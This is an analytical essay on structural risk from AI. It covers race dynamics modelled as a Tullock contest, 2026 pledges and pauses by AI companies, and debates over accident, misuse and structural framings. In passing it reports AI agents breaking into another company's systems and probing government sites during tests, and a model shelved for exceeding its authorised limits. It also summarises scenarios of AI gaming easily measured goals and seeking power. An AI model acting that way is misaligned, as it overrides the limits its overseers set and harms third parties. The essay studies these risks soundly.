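Another participant replied that car makers took decades to make seat belts standard. The first reader answered that customers hadn't wanted them, and cited a figure that only 2% of Ford buyers had paid an extra $27 for them. This helps explain the manufacturers' choice, but it weakens the comparison with AI. If customers undervalued a simple device that protected their own lives, they may be poor judges of the much more obscure dangers of AI.

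Dafoe replied that he had meant the developer's own safety, and perhaps the world's, not the safety of a customer choosing a product. Competition encourages safety when it helps a company win. He was concerned about the rest of safety, which competitors neglect because it doesn't help them win.

He accepted that externalities could make a race much worse, but denied that they were necessary. Someone may rationally accept a greater risk to themselves to keep up with a rival. The rival then has a reason to do the same, and both can end up taking more risk without either gaining an advantage. How far this goes depends on how much a little extra effort improves the chance of winning. Extra effort helps very little if the winner is decided by lottery or one competitor is far ahead, but it can help a great deal if the two are close.

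A standard economic model named after Gordon Tullock makes this precise. Two sides compete for a prize worth V. One spends x and the other spends y, and neither gets its spending back. "Spending" can include risk, so that a side spends 10 if it accepts danger to itself that it would pay 10 to avoid. The first side wins with probability

xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ),

where r measures how strongly the result depends on spending. If both sides spend the same amount x, one extra unit of spending is worth about rV/(4x) to the side that makes it. Both sides keep spending more until this equals the unit's cost of 1, which happens at x = rV/4 (the formula holds for r up to 2). For a prize of 100:

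| r | Each side spends | Each side's chance of winning | Each side's expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 50% | 37.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 1.5 | 37.5 | 50% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 50 | 50% | 0 |

Raising r from 0.5 to 1.5 makes each side spend three times as much, but the odds stay even. If the two sides agreed to go back to spending 12.5 each while r stayed at 1.5, either could spend one more unit and raise its chance of winning by about three percentage points, a gain worth 3 units. Each would therefore be tempted to break the agreement, even though it would benefit both.

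No bystander suffers in this model, so Dafoe was right that a contest can make people take too much risk even when they bear all of it. His argument still involves an externality, though, because whatever one side does to improve its chances reduces the other's. He acknowledged this and gave it as the reason competitors put more into winning than would be best for them as a group.

Harm to bystanders is an externality, and whether competitors have to pay for it still makes a big difference to how much occurs. Suppose r = 1.5, all the spending is risk, and each unit of risk a side takes on also does 4 units of harm to bystanders. The two sides take on 75 units in total, so bystanders suffer 300. If courts make the sides pay for this harm, each side loses 5 instead of 1 per unit of risk and takes on only 7.5 units. Harm to bystanders falls to 60, and they are compensated for it. But each side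 still loses 37.5 through risk and compensation combined, the same as before. Liability protects the public in this example, but it doesn't make the contest less wasteful for the competitors, who would still gain from an agreement to hold back.

### Pauses and pledges in 2026

If competition has these effects, one would expect AI companies to find it hard to slow down alone and to look for ways to slow down together. The events of 2026 only partly fit this prediction.

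In February 2026, Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly when every team's capability is known, since it can take more precautions the further ahead it is. Anthropic's new condition refers to competitors, so rivalry clearly played a part. How large a part is harder to know, since a company that wanted to escape a burdensome promise for other reasons could also point to its rivals.

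In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment.

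Neither company promised to slow down on its own. An obvious explanation is that hosting evaluators takes little time, while slowing down alone could make a company lose its position, but this is an inference about their motives. Amodei's second proposal goes further than Askell and colleagues intended. They wanted companies to agree on a minimum of safety work and otherwise keep competing, whereas an agreement on pace would limit competition over speed. Such an agreement would be harder to sustain and might attract more attention from competition authorities.

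Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). If those concerns were the reason for the delay, a company can sometimes put safety before speed without an industry-wide agreement.

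OpenAI provides more evidence of this. In July 2026, its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. In response, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August (OpenAI, 2026, *Path to Astra*).

OpenAI stopped more of its work in September. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that the company would resume training only when confident it had additional safeguards. Later that month, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Reuters (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits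 in internal tests.

These decisions count against the idea that a leading AI company can never risk stopping unless its rivals stop too. OpenAI's stated condition for resuming training concerned its own safeguards, not what its competitors did. The decisions count less against the narrower claim that competition makes companies neglect safety that doesn't help them win. OpenAI could expect the break-in to damage its reputation and perhaps bring legal trouble, so some of the harm fell on the company itself. A model that exceeds its authority is also a worse product. In Dafoe's terms, some of the safety OpenAI was trying to restore was part of the model's performance.

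The first pause also came after the agents had attacked another company, and the two-week delay may not have hurt OpenAI much. The September pause is a harder test because OpenAI made its end depend on better safeguards instead of a date, and each extra week gives competitors more time to catch up or pull ahead.

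## How far the framing of AI risk changed between 2019 and 2021

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers who studied extreme risks from AI gained a vocabulary for harms that no single person or system causes. There is little sign that AI policy or AI ethics as a whole changed in the same way. Interest in a wider range of AI disasters had already begun to grow before Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their article.

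### Agency and structure in AI ethics

The contrast between agency and structure reached AI ethics within nine months. In *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019) argued that most work in the field takes an "agency" approach, which tries to improve the technology and find someone to hold accountable. Like Zwetsloot and Dafoe, they wanted a "structural" approach to complement the agency approach. They called the risks "systemic risks" and cited Dafoe's 2018 agenda.

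They thought the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, showed what the agency approach can miss. Regulators and the public concentrated on the illegal sharing and use of personal data. This focus did nothing to stop political campaigns from using AI to target individual voters with propaganda, which any party could still do with lawfully obtained data.

In the main hypothetical example, an AI platform accurately predicts that in five years maize yields will fall by 20% in a region that grows 10% of the world's maize. Nobody uses the prediction maliciously. But growers hoard their maize, prices rise sharply, and the roughly 820 million people who are already short of food suffer most. Something similar happened in 2008, when large maize exporters banned exports.

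The predicted loss is only 2% of the world's maize. Suppose prices have to rise by 5% to make people use 1% less. The poor harvest alone would then raise prices by about 10%. If growers and exporting governments also hold back 5% of the world's supply, the shortage grows to 7% and prices rise by about 35%, mostly because of people's reaction to the shortage rather than the harvest itself.

But hoarding isn't always harmful. Storing grain in good years and selling it during a shortage makes the shortage milder, and five years' warning would give farmers elsewhere time to plant more. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues also saw great value in such forecasts, since governments could use them to protect the land and secure food supplies early. Whether the platform does harm on balance depends on what its users do with the warning.

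Another of their scenarios is closer to the security examples in the Lawfare article. A powerful country learns that its farmland will deteriorate more than a weaker neighbour's, which gives it a reason to seize the neighbour's land. An accurate forecast makes the country's future look worse than its present, as it does for a government that attacks because its rival is about to pull ahead.

The proposed remedy is surprisingly agent-centric. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues suggested that the platform share its forecasts only with appropriate recipients, under specific conditions, and coordinate with the bodies that monitor food prices. This could work if only one company has the forecast, but it achieves little if a rival sells the same information. Restricting access also favors whoever receives the forecast, and the paper reports a worry that commercial climate services will protect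 mainly those who can pay.

They were also rather optimistic about international cooperation, which they expected governments to want because systemic risks are collective. But as with the camera makers, each party can still gain by breaking a pact even when the risk is shared.

According to Schim van der Loeff and colleagues, the few works on AI ethics that acknowledged systemic risks did so in connection with warfare or the AI race. These researchers had an interest in finding a gap in the literature, but their account suggests that the idea of systemic risk had not spread far by the end of 2019.

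### Advanced AI without a single mind

Two other 2019 works moved away from the picture of a single superintelligent machine taking over the world, without using the language of structural risk.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services. Writers on superintelligence had often imagined an agent with its own goals that improves itself by rewriting its program. Drexler pointed out that AI research consists of tasks, such as designing and testing new algorithms, and that AI can take over those tasks gradually. Progress could then become very fast through improvements across a whole industry, without any machine that improves itself.

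Translation is his example of a safe service. A translation system might need more knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology than any human has, but its task is only to turn one text into another, which doesn't require plans for the future of the world.

Drexler described his model as "non-agent-centric", but by "agent" he meant an AI agent. A criminal who misuses one of the model's AI services still fits the agent-centric framing of risk, even though the service is not an agent.

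Some of the dangers on Drexler's list sound structural. One person's service may threaten another's job, privacy or military security without anyone meaning harm, and AI could become very good at pleasing the people it harms. But he worried less about competition than Dafoe did. He argued that competition provides "little incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI systems". He also thought human oversight needn't slow AI research much, because basic research could run fast with little guidance while people closely supervised the applications. If he was right, the trade-off between safety and performance is less severe than Dafoe feared.

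Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before the article, so the article cannot have prompted it. Drexler gives that date in a later review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, and judges that his model fits reality quite well, although language models developed in ways he hadn't anticipated.

Five weeks after the Lawfare article, *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described a gradual catastrophe. Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure over short periods, so institutions that rely on it will get better at reaching those goals than the ones they care about. A police force, for instance, can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime.

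In a hypothetical town with 1,000 crimes a year, residents report 60% of them. The police want fewer reports and use software to compare thousands of possible policies. Extra patrols would cut crime by 10%, leaving 540 reports. A tedious complaints form would cut the reporting rate to 45%, leaving 450. The software recommends the form, and the number of crimes stays at 1,000. Officials can find such shortcuts without AI, but software can search through far more of them.

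Christiano expected people to fix many of these failures at first, by choosing better measures or banning the worst shortcuts. As the systems grew more complex, people would also need AI to find the fixes, and would judge those fixes by other easily measured results. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

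The pressure on the slower country is structural, and so is the position of a police chief whose successor would face the same target. But the software's behaviour also fits a kind of accident that Amodei and colleagues described, in which a system learns from substitutes that are easier to evaluate than the right objective. Christiano presented the whole scenario as what might happen if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what people intend. He also wrote that none of his concerns were new.

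### Dafoe's 2020 essay

In September 2020, Dafoe published an essay on AI governance for longtermists, people who give great weight to how present choices affect the distant future. He distinguished three perspectives on advanced AI:

- The superintelligence perspective concerns an AI agent far more capable than any human.
- The ecology perspective replaces this agent with a varied population of AI systems, some of them like agents and others more like services or companies. Drexler's model is one of Dafoe's examples.
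- The general-purpose-technology perspective compares AI with steam power or electricity, which changed economies, armies and politics without being agents at all.

He then returned to structural risk. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, fast-moving armoured warfare, strategic bombing and climate change, and it's hard to blame any of these on one person's negligence or malice. Accidents and misuse, by contrast, "place responsibility on a person or group" who could have prevented the harm.

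The essay thus joins two contrasts. One concerns who is responsible for a harm, and the other concerns whether advanced AI will be a single agent. Dafoe associated structural risks with the ecology perspective and especially with the general-purpose-technology perspective. He had good reasons, because a world with many AI systems gives structure more chances to matter. But either answer about responsibility can go with either kind of AI:

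| | One agent could have prevented the harm | Changing one agent would hardly help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One dominant AI system | A laboratory far ahead of its rivals carelessly gives a superintelligent system the wrong objective | Several laboratories race, and whichever wins has taken too few precautions |
| Many AI systems | A criminal uses a commercial AI service to write a computer virus | Accurate harvest forecasts lead growers and governments to hoard |

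Dafoe recognised the case at the top right, writing that developers of superintelligence would have a strong incentive to cut corners if they believed they were in a winner-take-all race. So even a person who expects a single superintelligent system has reason to care about structure. Someone might also find superintelligence far-fetched and still think that criminals are the main problem.

The essay's other useful idea is the existential risk factor, a term Dafoe took from the philosopher Toby Ord. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or other permanent destruction of humanity's potential. A risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely without being its direct cause. Dafoe compared this with cancer, where persuading people not to smoke can do more good than investing in chemotherapy.

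Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 4% if the great powers stay at peace and 14% if they go to war, because a government at war takes fewer precautions. With a 20% chance of war, the total risk is 6%. If AI upsets the balance of power and raises the chance of war to 40%, the total risk rises to 8%. Bringing the chance of war back to 20% would then help as much as a technical advance that cut the risk by a quarter in both peace and war.

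Dafoe concluded that people who see superintelligence as the main danger should focus on the few groups likely to build it, while people who take the broader perspectives should spread their effort more widely and involve many more social scientists. One reader doubted that AI governance was a single subject, since knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't help much with economic inequality. Dafoe accepted that his broad approach made it harder to set priorities.

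### Processes that don't depend on particular agents

The most developed structural account of these years was *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published in March 2021 by Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher. It described processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps.

His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who walks in front. Changing the whole group's plan may be easier than persuading one person alone to stay away from the restaurant.

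The main story, "The Production Web", applies this to the economy. Software learns to do managers' jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, until they can mine, build and manufacture without human workers. They supply people with cheap goods, so any harm they do is hard to prove in court. By the time everyone realises that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people depend too heavily on the companies to stop them. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

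Critch then retold the story with different details. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and the rest must follow or lose influence. The ending is the same because all the versions involve competition to produce.

Suppose each of twenty companies independently has a 90% chance of refusing to automate on principle. The chance that all twenty refuse is only 12%. Once one company automates and its costs fall, the others have a stronger reason to follow, including those that refused at first.

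Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test of changing one agent can show that a risk is structural but doesn't explain why it persists. Critch explains this with a control loop, which is feedback that brings a process back on course after a disturbance. Critch called Zwetsloot and Dafoe's concept "fairly agent-agnostic" but thought they paid too little attention to such loops. In the Production Web, competition provides this feedback by removing slow companies, so an investigator would look for ways to weaken competitive pressure.

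Gilbert, who advised him on the concept, explained it in terms of roles. Understanding a market failure may depend more on knowing whether there are monopolies, unions or captured regulators than on knowing what any particular firm is likely to do.

Critch thought the agent-focused and agent-agnostic explanations were compatible, much as chemistry and biology can both describe a human body. People could make each AI system care strongly about human survival and also reduce the competitive pressure on companies. He considered both steps valuable and "arguably necessary".

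One commenter asked how the disaster could happen if the first of these succeeded. A company whose AI serves its shareholders could be fully automated and just as productive as its rivals. Why would it spend its resources in ways that harm the shareholders?

The harm could be an externality. Suppose there are 1,000 companies with separate owners. By using more water, each company earns its owners €5 million and does €20 million of damage, spread evenly across all the owners. A company's own owners bear only €20,000 of the damage it causes, so they want it to go ahead. When all 1,000 companies do the same, each group of owners gains €5 million and loses €20 million, even though every AI system has done what its owners wanted.

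But owners who could foresee this would have a very strong reason to agree on a limit, and good AI advice might help them reach one and check that others kept to it. The disagreement is largely about whether people with obedient AI systems could still fail to coordinate, even with their survival at stake. The Production Web doesn't isolate that question because it also involves ordinary misalignment, with companies pursuing opaque objectives left over from early training.

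All this evidence consists of stories, which can show that a process is conceivable but not that it is likely. Another commenter wanted a close study of one real process, including its causes and the evidence that it exists.

### What researchers believed in 2020

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked 135 people, mostly researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, to imagine that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. Seventy-five replied. They estimated how likely each of these scenarios was to have been the cause:

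- one hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world ("Superintelligence");
- many AI systems learn to seek influence and then fail catastrophically (the second part of Christiano's essay);
- AI systems pursue easily measured goals, so people gradually lose some of their influence over the future (the first part);
- humans fight a war that would not have been catastrophic without developments in AI;
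- somebody deliberately misuses AI, outside such a war.

The median estimate for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%. Respondents could also choose "other scenarios", which had a median of 20%. Individual answers varied widely, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

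"Structural risk" was not among the survey's scenarios, but war comes close, because AI helps to create the conditions for it even though people deliberately use the weapons. The scenario based on the first part of Christiano's essay is also partly structural. The mean estimate for each of these two scenarios was between 15% and 18%, and means, unlike medians, can be added. On a generous reading, then, the average respondent gave about a third of the probability to scenarios with a large structural element, and perhaps more if some of the "other scenarios" were structural. Counting only war would halve that share.

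Misaligned AI still got more attention. The median respondent gave the first three scenarios a combined 50%.

The best evidence of a change in beliefs is that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. If that is 52 of the 75 people who replied, the share among all 135 could be anywhere from 39% to 83%, depending on the 60 who didn't reply. Respondents were also recalling their earlier views, and they entered the field in different years. Clarke and colleagues added that some respondents may have come to expect other disasters first, without finding superintelligence any less plausible.

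There is no matching survey from 2018, so nobody can tell how much of this change came after the Lawfare article. Researchers filled in the questionnaire before Dafoe published his essay and Critch described his concept, so the results can't show the influence of either. Clarke and colleagues, who published in June 2021, thought almost all the scenarios other than superintelligence had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, which puts the start of the change around 2017.

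The sample was also narrow. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the survey with two earlier ones of 550 and 1,634 people with some claim to expertise in AI. Those surveys included many people outside the safety community. The 2020 results describe what specialists in AI risk believed, and Clarke and colleagues advised caution about the numbers even for that group.

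### Who took up the idea

The reading list of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course in AI safety, included the Lawfare article, and at least one forum commenter first encountered the term "structural risk" there. An AI alignment reading group at Oregon State University discussed Critch's post. So newcomers and students were encountering the idea, though reading about it may not have changed their work.

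In a comment on Dafoe's essay, a Cambridge researcher said that colleagues at two institutes there would agree with much of his account of the risks. The comment doesn't show whether Dafoe had persuaded them or had described what they already thought.

The citations mostly connect a small group of researchers. Critch credited Zwetsloot and Dafoe, and Clarke and Whittlestone later called his concept essentially the same idea as theirs. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett took their war scenario from Dafoe's 2018 agenda. That agenda, Drexler's report and Armstrong and colleagues' race model all came from the Future of Humanity Institute. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues are the main exception, but work from one London workplace is not enough to show a movement in AI ethics.

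Even within the circle, the idea had not reached everyone. Critch complained in 2021 that people in the humanities and social sciences were making most of the discoveries about such processes, while technical researchers concerned with existential risk gave the subject too little attention. One commenter thought this was unfair to the safety community. Critch considered *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) a promising exception. Dafoe wrote it with researchers at the AI company DeepMind who had studied how groups of AI systems learn to interact.

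Policy work continued to use the older categories. Arnold and Toner (2021) warned in *AI Accidents*, a July brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that fragile machine learning systems could fail unpredictably in cars, hospitals, power plants and weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had wanted research on accidents to continue, so the brief doesn't contradict them, but it shows that "accident" was still a natural heading for advice to governments more than two years after their article.

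Discussion of existential risk had not changed completely either. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes misaligned AI as still one of the most discussed risks in the existential risk community, and notes that many scenarios for this risk assume AI with at least human ability. It argues that the discussion should also cover less powerful systems, including those already in use. Dafoe had made a similar case two years earlier, and the need to repeat it suggests that most of his colleagues had not yet accepted it.

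## Objections that the structural perspective is vague

As the term "structural risk" spread, people began using it to mean different things. Most complaints about its vagueness appeared in forum posts and comments, and several came from people who favoured the structural perspective. The arguments are informal, and some are only a few lines long.

### A category or a way of looking

Clarke and Whittlestone clarified the term "structural risk" after noticing that forum users meant somewhat different things by it. They took many of their clarifications from a talk by Zwetsloot, so their reading is probably close to what he and Dafoe had in mind. They didn't mind loose usage by someone who only wanted to point out that technology can do harm without malice or incompetence. But they thought anyone estimating how much of the existential risk from AI is structural, or how much effort structural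 risk deserves, has to be clear about what the term means.

Clarke and Whittlestone treat structure primarily as a perspective. Anyone can look for the incentives behind any risk, including an accident or a crime, so there is no fixed list of structural risks. This makes it hard to say what share of the risk is structural, much as it is hard to say what share of history is economic.

A made-up example shows the problem with such shares. Suppose a laboratory has a 12% chance of causing a disaster, partly because competitors are pressing it to hurry and partly because its safety methods are unreliable. The chance would be 4% without the pressure, 3% with better methods, and 1% with both improvements. Competition then accounts for 8 of the 12 percentage points, or two thirds of the risk, and unreliable methods account for 9 points, or three quarters. The shares add up to more than 100% because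 most of the risk from each cause arises only in combination with the other.

Clarke and Whittlestone suggested asking instead how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other efforts. These questions can be answered in the example, where relieving the pressure removes 8 points and improving the methods removes 9. A funder could then compare what each would cost.

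The problem also affects the survey Clarke ran with Carlier and Schuett. Respondents gave separate estimates for war and for a hostile superintelligence, but a race between laboratories could contribute to either. Adding up the estimates for scenarios that look structural therefore gives only a rough idea of how much structural causes matter.

The machine learning researcher Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, called the clarifications a good primer but did not follow the advice, writing that "the large majority of AI x-risk" (existential risk) is structural. Taken literally, this is the kind of claim that Clarke and Whittlestone said makes no sense. But it can sensibly be read to mean that incentives would be an important cause of most of the existential catastrophes that AI could bring about.

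In a footnote, Clarke and Whittlestone allowed that someone could define structural risks as those for which structural causes are especially important, but warned that this category would have vague boundaries. It could still be useful. People use the word "tall" without difficulty even though its boundaries are vague, and the vagueness only becomes a problem when they try to count tall people.

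### Two groups, and a change of mind

Clarke and Whittlestone still thought the perspective brought two groups of risks into view. One consists of risks from AI that have structural causes, and they gave three examples:

- Uber's engineers restricted emergency braking because they were worried about how their car would compare with others.
- Researchers publish a language model because publication helps their reputation, and other people use it to produce misinformation on a large scale.
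- Competition leads competent people with no bad intentions to give up control to AI gradually, as in the first part of Christiano's 2019 essay.

The Uber crash can also count as an accident and the misinformation as misuse, while the gradual loss of control need not be either.

The other group is dangers that AI makes worse but that people wouldn't normally call AI risks. It includes the nuclear example, the loss of privacy, and the growth of monopolies, which AI could encourage by making work inside large companies easier to coordinate. None of these requires malice or incompetence. Clarke and Whittlestone added two that involve bad actors. AI could speed up research in dangerous fields such as biotechnology, or make misinformation so easy to produce that people no longer trust what they read and can't agree on how to respond to a global crisis.

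These are the two directions of influence from the Lawfare article under new names. The new names make it clearer where AI comes in the chain of events, since AI is directly involved in the harm in the first group and may be a long way from it in the second. Misinformation appears in both groups, which can overlap. Its two entries describe different parts of one story, in which researchers publish a model to advance their careers, propagandists use it, and years later a government can't persuade people to follow its advice in a pandemic.

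The terms are easy to confuse. Clarke and Whittlestone wrote that the nuclear, privacy and monopoly examples are separate from "misuse and structural risks", but they evidently meant misuse and accident risks.

In a comment on the post, Krueger called the distinction between the two groups "quite valuable" and hoped people would adopt it widely. But he disliked the description of the Uber crash as an accident, because he found it hard to believe that the engineers didn't realise they were making the car less safe.

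Clarke agreed that the crash wasn't simply an accident. But in a reply listed under *All of Sam Clarke's Comments + Replies*, Clarke wrote that sorting risks into misuse, accident and structural now seemed mostly to introduce "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". Failures may come from malice, incompetence or incentives, and often come from a complicated mixture of all three. One could call a risk misuse if the cause is mostly malice, an accident if mostly incompetence, and structural if mostly incentives, but Clarke thought it "pretty unclear" what "mostly" means.

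"Mostly" could refer to the cause whose removal would lower the risk the most. In the laboratory example, this would be the bad methods, by a narrow margin. But if researchers could realistically improve the methods only a little, while a treaty could remove nearly all the competitive pressure, the answer would be competition. The label then depends on what people can change, which may differ from year to year.

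In the comment, Clarke gives up the category but keeps the advice to think about incentives. Losing the category matters less to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who only asked analysts to add a perspective, than to anyone who has to list each risk exactly once.

### Does the word "structural" excuse people?

Krueger's post mainly criticizes the older categories. He argued that calling a disaster an "accident" absolves the people who researched, built or deployed the technology, although they should have known better. He also objected that "misuse" suggests someone intended the disaster, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger expected most of the danger to come from people who are "somewhat selfish" and will accept some existential risk for a large personal benefit. He considered this the default for any technology that can do great harm to others, unless governments regulate it.

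Suppose an entrepreneur would accept a 0.1% chance of dying in exchange for a fortune. Loggers face roughly that risk every year for an ordinary wage, so this preference isn't especially strange. But if the danger is that everyone dies, the same gamble would kill an expected eight million other people. The entrepreneur intends no harm and knows about the risk, so neither "misuse" nor "accident" describes the decision well.

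Rohin Shah, later first author on Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AI safety, had the opposite impression of the words. Shah replied that when a company deploys a product, "accident" sounds like an accusation. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing. To him, "structural" suggested that no particular person or organisation had done wrong.

Krueger thought this was a good point, and could see a rhetorical argument against talking about structure even where a structural framing describes reality better. But he worried that the word "accident" leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

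Much of the discussion was about whether calling something an "accident" rules out blame. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Jimmy Carter's commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. Another participant noted that in aviation an accident is any unplanned and undesired loss. But Olivier Coutu replied that road safety specialists are dropping the word because it suggests that nobody is at fault. Krueger later clarified that he objected less to the words "accident" and "misuse" than to treating them as a dichotomy.

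Shah is probably right about how "structural" sounds, but a structural explanation doesn't make anyone innocent. It would be reasonable to blame all ten camera makers, even though reforming one would do little good. In Sandy's case, though, perhaps nobody did anything wrong. The result of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test doesn't depend on whether the agent is guilty.

A company may be tempted to excuse almost any shortcut by saying that its rivals would have taken it anyway. That could be true, but the company is also part of the pressure that its rivals complain about.

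Blame can also help change the structure. If courts reliably penalize careless developers, every developer has a reason to take more care, including those who never appear in court. Punishing one company does much less if the others expect to go unpunished for the same conduct.

### Intended and unintended harm

Byrnes wanted to keep the distinction between an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on and one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. He said newcomers tend to assume that he is warning about the second case, even after he has insisted 25 times that he means the first. Krueger thought the accident-misuse distinction had probably been a useful simplification when Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 to make much the same point. But he worried that unless someone explains the structural causes, newcomers will imagine either a science-fiction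 machine that becomes conscious and rebels or "boring old robustness problems".

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also defended the distinction between harm that developers intend and harm that they don't. He classified the mixed case, in which someone tries to become a dictator but loses control of the AI, as an accident, because what the would-be dictator wanted doesn't matter once he can't achieve it.

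Krueger asked whether "intend" covers only what developers are trying to bring about or also what they know will happen. He wrote that "a known side-effect is not an accident."

A war example from Byrnes shows another ambiguity. Two countries each tell a powerful AI to help them win a war, and together the two systems kill everyone. By Byrnes's first wording, which concerns what people wanted to happen, the catastrophe is unintended because neither country wanted it. But his other wording concerns whether the AI does what its designers intended, and both systems fought as the generals wished. He classed the war as neither an accident nor misuse, and agreed with Krueger that these two don't make a good dichotomy for existential risk.

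It helps to separate the AI's behaviour from the outcome:

| | Someone wanted the harm | Nobody wanted the harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI behaves as intended | A terrorist's drone finds its victim | Two armies' AI systems fight as ordered and kill everyone |
| The AI behaves in unintended ways | The drone takes a wrong turn but still finds its victim | A cleaning robot breaks a vase |

Misuse covers the top left and accidents the bottom right. The bottom left is rare and resembles misuse. People who think only of accidents and misuse miss the top right, where Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear and railway examples belong. So Byrnes and Bensinger can keep their distinction between intended and unintended harm, as long as they specify what was intended.

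Byrnes thought unclear cases were exceptions he could mostly set aside. This makes sense given his greatest fear, an AI that seeks power and kills everyone, since its developers would have wanted neither the behaviour nor the outcome. Krueger thought the problem was more fundamental because people's intentions are always incomplete. A general who asks for victory hasn't considered every way of winning, and there may be no fact about whether he intended a method that never occurred to him.

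### The legal scale

As an alternative, Krueger turned to the law's grades of culpability. His post includes a slide on them, adapted from one by Henry Ashton, and Krueger listed five levels in his reply to Clarke. Suppose that a delivery company takes the spare motor out of its drones so that they can carry heavier parcels, and one of them falls and kills a passer-by. The levels would apply as follows:

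- Intent: the company wanted to kill the passer-by. Krueger equated this level roughly with misuse.
- Oblique intent: the company only wanted to carry heavier parcels, but knew that the change would kill someone.
- Recklessness: the company knew that the change might kill someone and went ahead.
- Negligence: the company didn't know about the danger but should have.
- Accident: nobody could have expected the company to know.

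The scale's main advantage is its three middle levels. Krueger expected most of the danger from AI to come from conduct at these levels, and people who can choose only between "accident" and "misuse" have to mislabel it.

The legal definitions are stricter than the short labels suggest. In English law, oblique intent generally requires that the defendant knew the result was virtually certain, so a developer who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe is at most reckless. Recklessness also requires that the risk was unreasonable to take, which depends on what is at stake. People often take a one-in-200 chance of breaking a window, but the same chance of killing someone is harder to justify.

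A defendant who never noticed the risk can be negligent but not reckless. Two companies could therefore release the same system with the same precautions and end up at different levels of fault because only one had studied the danger. This gives companies a reason not to investigate, although courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

When another participant suggested replacing "accident" with "recklessness" or "gross negligence", Bensinger objected that machine learning researchers would see nothing reckless in their own thinking and conclude that the warning was about someone else. He also feared that arguments about developers' psychology would distract people from the properties of the AI itself.

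The scale also leaves out incentives, because it grades one agent's state of mind. In Armstrong and colleagues' race between five teams, with µ = 1 and e = 1, each team knowingly accepts an 80% chance of disaster. The scale rates all five as reckless, the same as a lone inventor who runs that risk out of curiosity. Stopping the inventor removes the danger, while stopping one of the five teams lowers it only to 75%, so a government would have to deal with the two cases quite differently.

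Ordinary punishment also has the problem that no court would remain after an existential catastrophe to try those responsible. Endangerment offences avoid this because they penalise people for creating a danger, whether or not harm follows. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) discusses these offences, along with recklessness and "deployment-based culpability", in relation to AI and criminal law. An offence that applied to every developer would also change incentives, so the legal and structural approaches could lead to the same policy here.

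### Three cases under five definitions

If the structural perspective can be applied to any risk, it may seem to rule nothing out. That isn't a flaw in a perspective, just as it isn't a flaw in economics that everything has a cost. But a category of risk that includes every risk is useless, so it matters whether the proposed definitions of structural risk exclude anything and whether they agree with each other.

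Structural risk has at least five definitions. Besides the test of changing one agent, people have defined it by the presence of incentives, by incentives as the main cause, and by the absence of accident and misuse. In *What we're missing*, a forum post that argues for the importance of structural risks, Justin defined them as those in which harm arises from "an accumulation of events". The table applies each definition to the Uber crash, to a language model that researchers publish to advance their careers and propagandists then use, and to a government that launches a nuclear first strike because AI has exposed its missiles.

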